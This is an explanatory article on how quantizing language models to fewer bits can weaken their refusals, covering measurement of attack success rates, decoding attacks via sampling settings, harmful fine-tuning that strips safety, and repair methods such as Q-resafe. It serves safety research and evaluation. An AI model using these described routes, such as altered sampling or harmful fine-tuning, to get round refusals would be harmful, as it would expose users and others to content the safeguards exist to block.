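# Repairing the safety behaviour of language models after quantization, and what the repair costs

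## What is quantization, and why might a quantized model need its safety repaired?

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its numbers in fewer bits. Most of those numbers are weights, which the model learns in training and multiplies with its inputs to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Developers usually release open models with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, the 27 billion weights of Google's Gemma 3 27B take up 54 GB of memory. At 4 bits they take up 14.1 GB, according to the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025). A reduction of that size often lets a model fit on one graphics card instead of several.

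Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, and a well-made 4-bit copy usually does ordinary tasks about as well as the original. But some copies comply with harmful requests that the original refused. This happens partly because of the rounding itself and partly because of how quantizers, the programs that do the rounding, measure the quality of their results.

### Rounding four weights to a grid

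An integer of *b* bits can take 2^*b* values, so a 4-bit integer has 16. Uniform quantization lays that many evenly spaced points over the range of a group of weights and stores, for each weight, the number of the nearest point. Two settings fix the grid. The scale *S* is the distance between neighbouring points, and the zero-point *Z* is the integer that stands for the real number 0. In the version that Rakka and colleagues give,

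$$S=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^b-1},\qquad Z=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{-w_{\min}}{S}\right),\qquad q=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{S}\right)+Z,$$

where *q* is the stored integer, cut off at 0 and 2^*b* − 1 if it would fall outside. To use the weight again, the computer calculates *S*(*q* − *Z*).

For example, the weights −0.30, 0.07, 0.18 and 0.45 have a range of 0.75. A 4-bit grid has 15 steps, so the scale *S* is 0.75/15 = 0.05 and the zero point *Z* is 0.30/0.05 = 6.

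| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.05 | Stored integer | Value read back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −6.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.18 | 3.6 | 10 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.45 | 9.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

On this grid no weight moves by more than half a step, 0.025. A 2-bit grid would have only four points, at −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.50, and the weight 0.07 would become 0. An outlier causes similar errors even at 4 bits. If the last weight were 3.30 instead of 0.45, the scale would grow to 0.24, and the weight 0.07 would again round to 0. Quantizers therefore split each weight matrix into small groups, often of 64 or 128 weights, and give each group its own scale. Many also use a symmetric grid, which fixes *Z* at 0 so that it doesn't need to be stored.

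The scales also take up storage. A 16-bit scale for every four weights would add 4 bits per weight, doubling the storage for 4-bit weights. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight, which *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) cut to 0.127 by quantizing the scales as well. From here on, "bits per weight" means the average including all such extras, so a "4-bit" model normally uses somewhat more than 4.

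### What the smaller numbers save

The plainest saving is memory. Speed is less simple, because it depends on whether the chip spends its time fetching numbers or multiplying them.

Weight-only quantization, also written W4A16, stores the weights in 4 bits and leaves the activations (the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next) in 16. It saves no arithmetic, because common graphics cards have no instruction for multiplying a 4-bit integer by a 16-bit number, so the program converts each weight back to 16 bits just before using it. The model still runs faster, because generating a token means reading all the weights from memory, which takes longer than the multiplying. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) timed a 7-billion-weight Llama model serving one user on a consumer card, the RTX 4090. Generating 20 tokens took 310 milliseconds, while processing a 200-token prompt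 took 10 milliseconds. The card can perform about 165 operations for every byte it fetches, but generation at 16 bits requires only about one. Storing the weights in 4 bits raises that to about four, so generation could in theory run up to four times as fast.

Measured speedups vary with the chip and the baseline software. Lin and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.2 to 3.3 times over a widely used 16-bit implementation. Rakka and colleagues cite 211.5 tokens per second for a 4-bit Llama 3 8B on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, compared with 135.8 at 16 bits, a speedup of about 1.6 times.

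A server that answers many users at once reuses each weight it fetches, so the multiplications matter more to its speed. W4A4 quantization speeds them up by rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits, which lets chips that support it do the arithmetic in low precision. Activations are harder to round than weights. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that in large models a handful of activation dimensions have values up to 20 times larger than the rest, and these act like the 3.30 in the example above. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, measured the effect of W4A4 rounding on perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text (lower is better). When they rounded the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with no further precautions, its perplexity rose from 7.23 to 118.39. It rose only to 8.29 with OSTQuant,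 which first rescales and rotates the numbers to spread out the outliers.

### How a quantizer chooses its rounding

Post-training quantization (PTQ) starts from a finished model and does little or no further training. The simplest version rounds every weight to the nearest grid point. Better versions run a small set of texts, the calibration data, through the model and choose the rounding that least disturbs each layer's output. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, write the goal for one layer as

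$$\arg\min_{\widehat{W}}\ \lVert WX-\widehat{W}X\rVert_2^2,$$

where *W* holds the original weights, Ŵ the quantized ones, and *X* the layer's inputs when the model reads the calibration texts. The quantity is called the reconstruction error. In the four-weight example, inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an output of 0.40 both before and after rounding, since the two errors cancel. Inputs of 1, 3, 1 and 1 give 0.54 before and 0.50 after. The same rounding is thus harmless on some inputs and harmful on others, and the calibration texts determine which inputs the quantizer takes into account.

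Quantization-aware training (QAT) runs the model with rounded weights during training, and each update adjusts the weights to reduce the error that rounding causes. Rounding has no useful derivative, so the training algorithm substitutes an approximation. QAT tends to preserve the model's performance better than post-training quantization (PTQ) at low bit counts, but it takes much more computing, so PTQ remains the usual choice for large models.

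Six quantizers recur in the research on safety:

- AWQ (PTQ, weight-only) enlarges the weights that meet the largest activations before rounding, which reduces their relative error.
- GPTQ (PTQ, weight-only) rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the columns still to come to offset the error; Frantar and colleagues needed about four GPU hours for a model of 175 billion weights.
- AQLM (PTQ), by Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization*, replaces the grid with learned tables of vectors and stores each group of weights as a sum of table entries, at 2 to 4 bits per weight.
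- LLM-QAT (QAT), by Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-QAT*, trains the quantized model to reproduce the full-precision model's token probabilities on 100,000 texts that a full-precision model generated.
- QLoRA freezes the weights in a 4-bit format whose grid points crowd together near zero, where most weights lie, and trains small 16-bit matrices on top.
- LLM.int8() rounds weights and activations to 8 bits but handles the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16.

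The distinction between PTQ and QAT is blurry. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of safety repair, counts AQLM as PTQ, although AQLM tunes its tables on calibration data. It counts QLoRA as QAT, although QLoRA's 4-bit weights never change.

### Why an accurate copy can still lose its refusals

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, and it continues a harmful request as readily as any other. It learns to refuse in a later stage called safety tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes a pipeline in which developers first train the model on good example answers. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. When the human judges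 prefer refusals to harmful answers, the model learns to refuse.

The usual quantization objectives don't directly measure safety behaviour. Reconstruction error sums the differences between the original and quantized layers' outputs on calibration texts, which are typically encyclopedia articles or web pages. LLM-QAT trains the quantized model to match the original's token probabilities, so in principle it could preserve the original's refusals. But Liu and colleagues generated their training texts from random first tokens, which would seldom produce a harmful request, and they tested pre-trained Llama models, which had no safety tuning to preserve.

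According to Wee and colleagues, the pre-trained and safety-tuned models give nearly the same probabilities for most tokens, and the difference that matters for safety is in the few tokens where they differ. Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives 52% to a first word that opens a refusal and 48% to one that opens a helpful answer. A shift of three percentage points from the first to the second makes the helpful opening more likely, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from the first word. An objective that weights every token equally barely changes, because the shift is averaged over thousands of ordinary tokens.

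A model can have a lower, and therefore better, perplexity but be less safe. Wee and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B in full precision. The pre-trained version had a perplexity of 6.14 on Wikipedia text and an accuracy of 50.3% on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. The tuned version had a perplexity of 7.23 and an accuracy of 62.6%. If a quantized copy of the tuned version drifted back towards the pre-trained one, it would look like an improvement by perplexity alone.

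This argument establishes that there is a blind spot, but not how large it is. A quantizer with no reconstruction error would keep every refusal, and one with very small error should keep most of them, so an 8-bit copy should lose fewer refusals than a 4-bit one. How much safety models lose in practice has to be measured, and researchers disagree about it.

### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of a set of harmful requests that the model fulfils, so a lower ASR is safer. A common set is AdvBench, which has 520 harmful instructions, so one more fulfilled request raises the ASR by about 0.2 percentage points. The ASR depends on how the experimenter words the surrounding instructions and how randomly the model picks its tokens, so two ASRs are comparable only when those settings match.

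Measuring attack success requires deciding whether each answer fulfils the request. The simplest method is a string match, which searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This wrongly counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and gibberish as a successful attack. The second mistake is a particular concern with quantized models, because a badly rounded model may produce nonsense. A classifier, a second model trained to label answers as harmful or harmless, can catch both mistakes but makes errors of its own. Human judges can settle doubtful answers, but they are too slow and expensive to review the thousands of answers that a comparison of quantizers produces.

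Chen and colleagues checked their string match against two other automatic measures. For a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the string match gave an ASR of 42.4% and the classifier from HarmBench, a standard test suite, gave 41.5%. For an 8-bit copy, they gave 39.1% and 38.9%. GPT-4, grading harm from 1 to 5, gave the 4-bit copy an average score of 2.69 and the 8-bit copy 2.54. The close agreement makes it unlikely that gibberish inflated these results, but the comparison covers only one model and does not replace human review.

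### The tools of further tuning: LoRA and DPO

If a quantized model has lost refusals, the obvious remedy is to teach them again. Updating all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so most tuning of quantized models uses low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes a weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns and adds the product of two thin matrices:

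$$h = W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

Here *x* is the layer's input, *h* is its output, *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, and the rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together contain *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million frozen ones.

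If the model is quantized, the developer can leave *A* and *B* in 16 bits, as QLoRA does, but they then take up an extra 0.06 bits of memory per weight in the example just given, and a full bit per weight at a rank of 128. If the developer instead adds *BA* to the quantized weights and rounds again, small corrections can vanish. Suppose tuning moves the second weight of the earlier example from its stored value of 0.05 to 0.07. The nearest grid point is still 0.05, so rounding undoes the change.

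LoRA determines which numbers change, and a separate rule has to say in which direction. For safety that rule is often direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*_w and a dispreferred answer *y*_l, for instance a harmful request with a refusal and a compliant reply. Rafailov and colleagues started from the reinforcement-learning goal described above, in which a constant β sets how strongly the penalty ties the model π to a fixed reference model π_ref. The best model for a given reward *r* then satisfies

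$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between the two rewards. In that difference the last term cancels, and with it the need for a separate reward model. What remains is a loss that ordinary training can minimise:

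$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

averaged over all the pairs. At the start the tuned model and the reference are identical, both log-ratios are 0, and the loss is −log ½ = 0.693. Now let training raise the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2 and lower that of the other to −3. The refusal has become about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference, and the compliant reply about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.01, the value that Chen and colleagues list for their repair, the bracket equals 0.01 × (2 + 3) = 0.05 and the loss is −log σ(0.05) = 0.668.

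So a large change in behaviour has barely reduced the loss. With β = 0.1, the same two ratios would have reduced it to 0.474. DPO weights each pair by how far the model is from ranking it correctly, and at β = 0.01 that weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart. A small β lets the model move further from its reference, which helps when refusals have to be restored quickly but risks reducing utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

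### Two repairs and their price

A quantized model can be repaired by further tuning of this kind or by mixed precision, which stores some weights in more bits than the rest. For safety, this means scoring the weights by how much they matter for safe answers, then keeping the top-ranked ones in, say, 16 bits and reducing the others to 4. People had the idea of keeping a few important weights at higher precision before it was used for safety, and Lin and colleagues rejected it for AWQ because mixed formats are awkward for hardware.

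Wee and colleagues object to repair after quantization in general, arguing that it needs additional curated data and gives up the efficiency that was the reason for quantizing. Whether they are right depends on how much data and computing a repair requires, and how much compression is lost when part of the model is stored in more bits again.

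## How much safety does quantization take away?

Published results for 4-bit copies range from losing most of a model's refusals to losing none, and some copies refuse more often than their originals. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Some of the highest attack success rates (ASRs) include the effects of altered sampling or further training, and others count nonsense as compliance. The rest comes from real differences between copies, because two 4-bit copies of the same model contain different rounding errors and can behave differently.

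### The 42.4% figure for Llama-2

Chen and colleagues report some of the sharpest declines in safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat, their main test model, fulfilled 0.3% of harmful AdvBench requests at 16 bits. At 4 bits it fulfilled 16.9% with LLM-QAT, 18.5% with AQLM, 42.3% with QLoRA and 42.4% with AWQ. Utility hardly changed. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the original scored 6.65 and the four quantized versions scored between 6.40 and 6.71.

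But the 0.3% and AWQ's 42.4% come from different tests. Chen and colleagues tested AWQ with a decoding attack, which changes how the program picks each token without changing the request. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be picked. Top-k sampling limits the choice to the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Under unusual settings, even an unquantized model may open with a compliant word that it would rarely produce by default.

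| Sampling setting | 16-bit original, ASR | AWQ 8-bit, ASR | AWQ 4-bit, ASR | Rise at 4 bits, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | 7.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% | 4.5 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% | 12.1 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% | 16.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 13.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% | 17.3 |

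The original model scores 18.2 to 29.8% in this test, depending on the sampling settings, and 4-bit AWQ adds 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points. The quantized model's 42.4% was measured at top-p 0.7, where the original scores 25.1%. The paper's text compares it with 29.8%, the original's score at temperature 0.95. For the other model in the study, Gemma-7B-Instruct, changing the sampling settings made little difference to the original's score, and 4-bit AWQ added 5.7 to 7.5 points.

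In a separate comparison of bit widths in the same study, Llama-2 quantized with AWQ has an ASR of 17.4% at 4 bits and 10.5% at 8 bits, presumably with ordinary sampling. Compared with 0.3%, the 4-bit figure would be an increase of 17 points. This is probably the closest the study comes to a clean estimate of the effect of rounding on this model.

The 8-bit results in the table are harder to explain. An 8-bit grid has 255 steps and a 4-bit grid has 15, so the 8-bit errors should be about 17 times smaller. Yet the 8-bit copy was only 0.9 to 3.3 points safer than the 4-bit one. Researchers who tested other models at 8 bits mostly found changes of a few points or less.

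### Damage from fine-tuning

As Chen and colleagues ran them, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also trained the model on example conversations. For the 16.9 to 42.3% quoted above, these came from UltraChat, a collection of harmless dialogues. Training on harmless text can itself weaken refusals, and Chen and colleagues report no score for a 16-bit model trained on the same dialogues, so readers can't separate that effect from the effect of quantization.

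Going from 8 bits to 4 raised the ASR by only 1.4 points with AQLM, 1.8 with LLM-QAT and 0.6 with QLoRA. Most of the damage was already present at 8 bits, where rounding is slight, which suggests that the training is the main cause. Rounding clearly matters too at 2 bits, where the ASRs reach 40.1%, 36.9% and 82.0%, respectively.

For harmful training data, the study does compare the quantized copies with the 16-bit model after the same training. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 for five passes on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The 16-bit model's ASR rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, and the 4-bit copies reached 71.2 to 85.3%. Training alone thus added about 50 points, and the quantized copies were 21 to 35 points higher still. With 100 harmful examples, the 16-bit model reached 80.3% and the copies 81.9 to 95.7%, so the gap shrank to between 2 and 15 points. For Gemma, one of the copies,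 made with AQLM, had a lower ASR than the 16-bit model (66.0% against 70.0%).

These numbers come from models trained on harmful text. The risk from downloading an ordinary 4-bit copy is different and smaller.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also separates the two kinds of damage. The researchers kept the fine-tuning process the same, including quantization and LoRA, but replaced the new training answers with ones the model had generated itself. Safety improved after one pass through the data and ended slightly below the starting point. Training on new data reduced safety far more. The researchers concluded that most of the loss comes from the new content and little from the process itself.

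### Smaller changes in newer models

Researchers often find modest changes in safety when they quantize a model without training it on anything new. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) used AWQ and GPTQ to make 4-bit copies of Gemma-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 English instructions that a model should refuse, the original models had attack success rates (ASRs) of 3.2 to 6.1%. The copies' ASRs ranged from 0.1 points lower to 2.9 points higher than the originals'.

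They also tested the models on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, and varied the sampling much as Chen and colleagues had. ASR changed by between −0.7 and +2.3 points. Gemma-7B-Instruct appears in both studies. Under altered sampling, 4-bit AWQ raised its ASR by about 6 points on AdvBench and lowered it by 0.7 points on HEx-PHI, so whether ASR rises or falls can depend on the requests and the judge.

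Losses were larger outside English. MultiJail contains the same harmful requests in several languages, and Al Hakim and colleagues measured the share of safe answers:

| Model | Language | 16-bit original | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 43.9% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
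| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 72.3% |

One reason may be weaker safety tuning in Korean and Arabic, since refusals that were only slightly more likely than compliance are the easiest to reverse. This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, because Llama was already unsafe in both languages before quantization. Some of the loss may also come from irrelevant or garbled answers, which the judge put in a separate category that doesn't count as safe. Two 8-bit methods, LLM.int8() and the floating-point format FP8, stayed within 3.6 points of the original in every language.

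Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found an even smaller loss of safety. They tested six models of 1.7 to 9 billion weights on 313 forbidden requests, with each model always choosing the most probable token. At 8 bits, and at 4 bits in NF4 (the format that QLoRA uses), the share of harmful answers stayed within three percentage points of the original's. None of the six NF4 copies gave more harmful answers than its original. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report an attack success rate of 23.9% for an NF4 copy, but they give no 16-bit figure from the same test to compare it with.

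No quantization method is safest in every case. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) audited 66 quantized variants of four models in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. In an earlier version of the study, they compared AWQ with QUIK, which keeps some outlying weights unquantized, on 1,067 difficult safety questions, and the ranking reversed between two models. Llama-3.1-8B gave 93.1% safe answers at 16 bits, 93.3% with 4-bit QUIK and 89.5% with AWQ. Mistral-7B gave 84.8% before quantization, 76.4% with QUIK and 83.1% with AWQ.

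### When broken copies look dangerous

A model's measured attack success rate (ASR) can come entirely from gibberish scored as compliance. Al Hakim and colleagues found an extreme case when they quantized Gemma-7B-Instruct with SmoothQuant, which rounds weights and activations to 8 bits. The quantized model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet its measured ASR was 100% on both English test sets. They recognised the failure and excluded this quantized model from their analysis.

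Partial failures are easier to miss. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The 1.7-billion-weight model fulfilled 56.7% of them at 16 bits and 77.6% at 4 bits. But the researchers classed 42% of the 4-bit copy's answers as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3.1% of the original's. Quantization also cut the model's score on a programming test from 41.5% to 9.2%. A copy this damaged needs better quantization before safety training. Prosvirnin and colleagues quantized the same model to NF4, a 4-bit format, and saw harmful answers fall slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

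The larger model, Qwen3-4B, stayed coherent, but its safety results were mixed. On 300 SORRY-Bench requests, plain 4-bit rounding raised the share it fulfilled from 14.7% to 19.0% (13 more requests), while AWQ lowered it to 11.0%. Differences of that size could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a rise from 42.7% to 53.7% on DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model goes along with requests to deceive. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization affects subtle, morally grey requests more than blatant ones.

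Quantization can make a model's answers unsafe or incoherent, and human judges can tell these failures apart. Kharinaev and colleagues had five linguists rate answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Safe answers fell from 90.6% in the original model to 78.8% in a 2-bit copy made with the quantizer QuIP#. Unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, which accounts for about half of that loss. Gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, which accounts for nearly all the rest.

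### Large losses in coherent copies

Some copies stay fluent and still lose most of their refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion weights. He looked for copies whose answers kept their quality, within two points, while refusals fell by ten points or more. Quality here meant BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies fell into this group:

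| Model | AWQ, change in refusals | GPTQ, change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 points | −20.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 points | −12.3 points |
| Phi-2 | – | −55.5 points |

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. All of these copies stayed in the group under the second judge's labels.

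The largest losses call for caution because both quantized copies of Llama-3.2-1B scored more than eight points higher than the original on BERTScore. Rounding the weights shouldn't improve a model that much, so something else may have changed too, such as the style of the answers or the way the software formatted the prompts. The 3B and 7B models show no such jump, so their losses look more reliable.

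The same study also tested another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, which is popular in llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. Q4_K_M changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, while the largest changes under AWQ and GPTQ were 56.8 and 51.4 points. Llama.cpp's 2-bit format changed the rate by up to 16.4 points.

### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

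The audits disagree even about the direction of the effect. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, examined whether compression and higher temperature compound each other. Their study is among those in which 4-bit copies changed little or refused more, according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

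Kaya set out to explain why the audits disagree. Quantizing a model to 4 bits introduces a particular set of small errors. Any errors of that size might shift a given model's safety in the same direction, in which case the audits conflict because they test different models. Alternatively, the direction might depend on the particular errors, so that the safety of two quantized copies of the same model could shift in different directions.

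Kaya made 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B by rounding each weight to the nearest grid point, with groups of 64 and 4.5 bits per weight. Each copy and its original then received the same prompts, in two tests:

- The forced start uses 562 harmful requests and writes the first eight tokens of a compliant answer for the model. It measures how readily the model carries on.
- The free start uses 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get round refusals, and lets the model open its own answer.

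A judge model labelled the answers, and Kaya chose the main tests in advance. The models always picked the most probable token, so running the same weights twice gave identical text.

Before turning to 4 bits, Kaya measured how much the labels change at 8 bits, where the model predicts ordinary text practically as well as the original. Even so, only 7 to 35% of the 8-bit copy's forced-start answers matched the original's token for token, and the label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. These changes went both ways and cancelled out, so the rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 points, which is within chance.

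A list of requests that the original model refused and the quantized copy fulfilled is weak evidence of damage. Responses from the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B were labelled differently from the original's on 104 of the 562 forced-start requests, but 52 changed in each direction, so the overall rate did not change. Larsen found similar instability in *The Instability of Safety* without changing the weights. When he varied only the temperature and the random seed, 18 to 28% of harmful prompts drew both refusals and compliance.

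Two of Kaya's 4-bit results stood out from this background, in opposite directions. With a forced start, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original. With a free start, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. Neither model changed significantly in the other test, and Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly in either.

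The Llama copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

Kaya tested whether the pattern of the rounding errors mattered by building models with artificial errors in place of the real ones. In the four-weight example from the previous section, the errors were 0, −0.02, +0.02 and 0. Reversing their signs gives 0.09 and 0.16 in place of 0.05 and 0.20. Doubling them gives 0.03 and 0.22. Shuffling them moves the same errors to other weights in the group. Kaya also replaced the errors with random noise of equal overall size.

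The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers from the original, in percentage points. Kaya ran the full set of controls only for the two cases where the 4-bit copy had shifted. For Qwen3-4B with a forced start, Kaya ran four controls (one reversed, two shuffled and one with noise), and all stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
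|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Errors shuffled or replaced by noise (mean of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Errors halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Errors doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4 (4-bit floating point) | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Mixed 4/6-bit | +8.0 | – |

The direction of each shift depended mainly on the specific errors that rounding produced. Shuffled and random errors of the same size caused almost no shift on average. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion.

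The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. The three shuffled versions of Llama shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, about half the real shift on average, while the three noise versions shifted by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. With only six random versions per model, the average is rough. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift would occur whatever the sign of the errors.

The other quantizers in the table support the same reading. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither. Q4_K_M uses 5.0 bits per weight, but the extra bits don't explain its result, because a finer-grained version of the default format uses the same number and still raised Qwen's harmful answers by 4.1 points. The mixed 4/6-bit recipe, at 4.77 bits per weight, keeps some matrices in some layers at 6 bits, chosen by their position in the model rather than their effect on safe answers.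 It did not remove Qwen's shift.

This helps explain why Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often, while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no change and the GPTQ copy complied less. The two studies used different prompts, and probably different software and calibration texts. Knowing which quantizer made a copy isn't enough to predict how the copy will behave.

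Kaya's results cover three small models and answers of at most 128 tokens. The size of Qwen's shift is also uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of answers by hand, without knowing which copy of the model wrote each answer, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge's estimate of 6.2 points is lower mainly because many answers ended just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to label those harmless.

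### Deciding whether a copy needs repair

To find out whether a 4-bit copy has lost refusals, a developer has to test it against its own original with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. Simpler checks can miss the loss. In Kaya's experiment, the half-size errors made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed how well it predicted ordinary text. Bits per weight didn't predict the shifts either.

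Internal measurements have not reliably identified which models quantization has made less safe. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that separates refusing from complying. Kaya found that rounding moved both models along this direction, but it also moved several builds whose behaviour stayed the same. Kadadekar tried four kinds of internal measurement, and none reliably picked out the dangerous copies. Checking how much the wording of refusals had drifted worked better, flagging all ten copies that had lost refusals with little or no loss of quality. However, he tuned that check on the same 51 combinations, so it would need recalibrating for other models and software.

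The test also has to be large enough. If a share *c* of the labels changes between original and copy, and the net shift is small, then with *n* prompts the 95% margin of error on the shift is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}.$$

In Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen, *c* was 0.18 and *n* was 562, which gives a margin of 3.5 points. With 100 prompts, the margin would be 8.3 points, too wide to detect the 6.2-point shift. Running an 8-bit copy through the same test shows how many labels change when the model is essentially intact. An individual can do this kind of testing, since Kaya's logged runs, covering every build and control, took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory.

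The comparison should also include the settings of the serving software. Many servers also quantize the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) found that after quantizing only the cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. A developer who tests the weights with an unquantized cache would not see that loss.

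How a model handles harmless requests matters as much as how it handles harmful ones. The only fault Kaya found in the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B was that it refused harmless requests, and training it to refuse more would probably make this worse. Several other copies, including both of Kaya's Q4_K_M builds, showed no significant loss of safety in the tests run on them, so those results give no reason to patch them.

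## How does Q-resafe retrain a quantized model?

Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues' repair method, combines DPO and LoRA with a rule for choosing which weights to change. It starts with a quantized model, the full-precision model it was made from and a set of prompts. Both models answer every prompt, and their answers become preference pairs. Q-resafe then scores the quantized model's weights by their influence on its answers and trains a LoRA update for the highest-scoring ones. It rounds the update to the same low-bit format and adds it to the quantized weights.

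Q-resafe also has a version that needs no training and keeps selected weights in 16 bits. Chen and colleagues write on their project page that Q-resafe restores safety "without retraining", which is true only of this version.

### Making preference pairs without human labels

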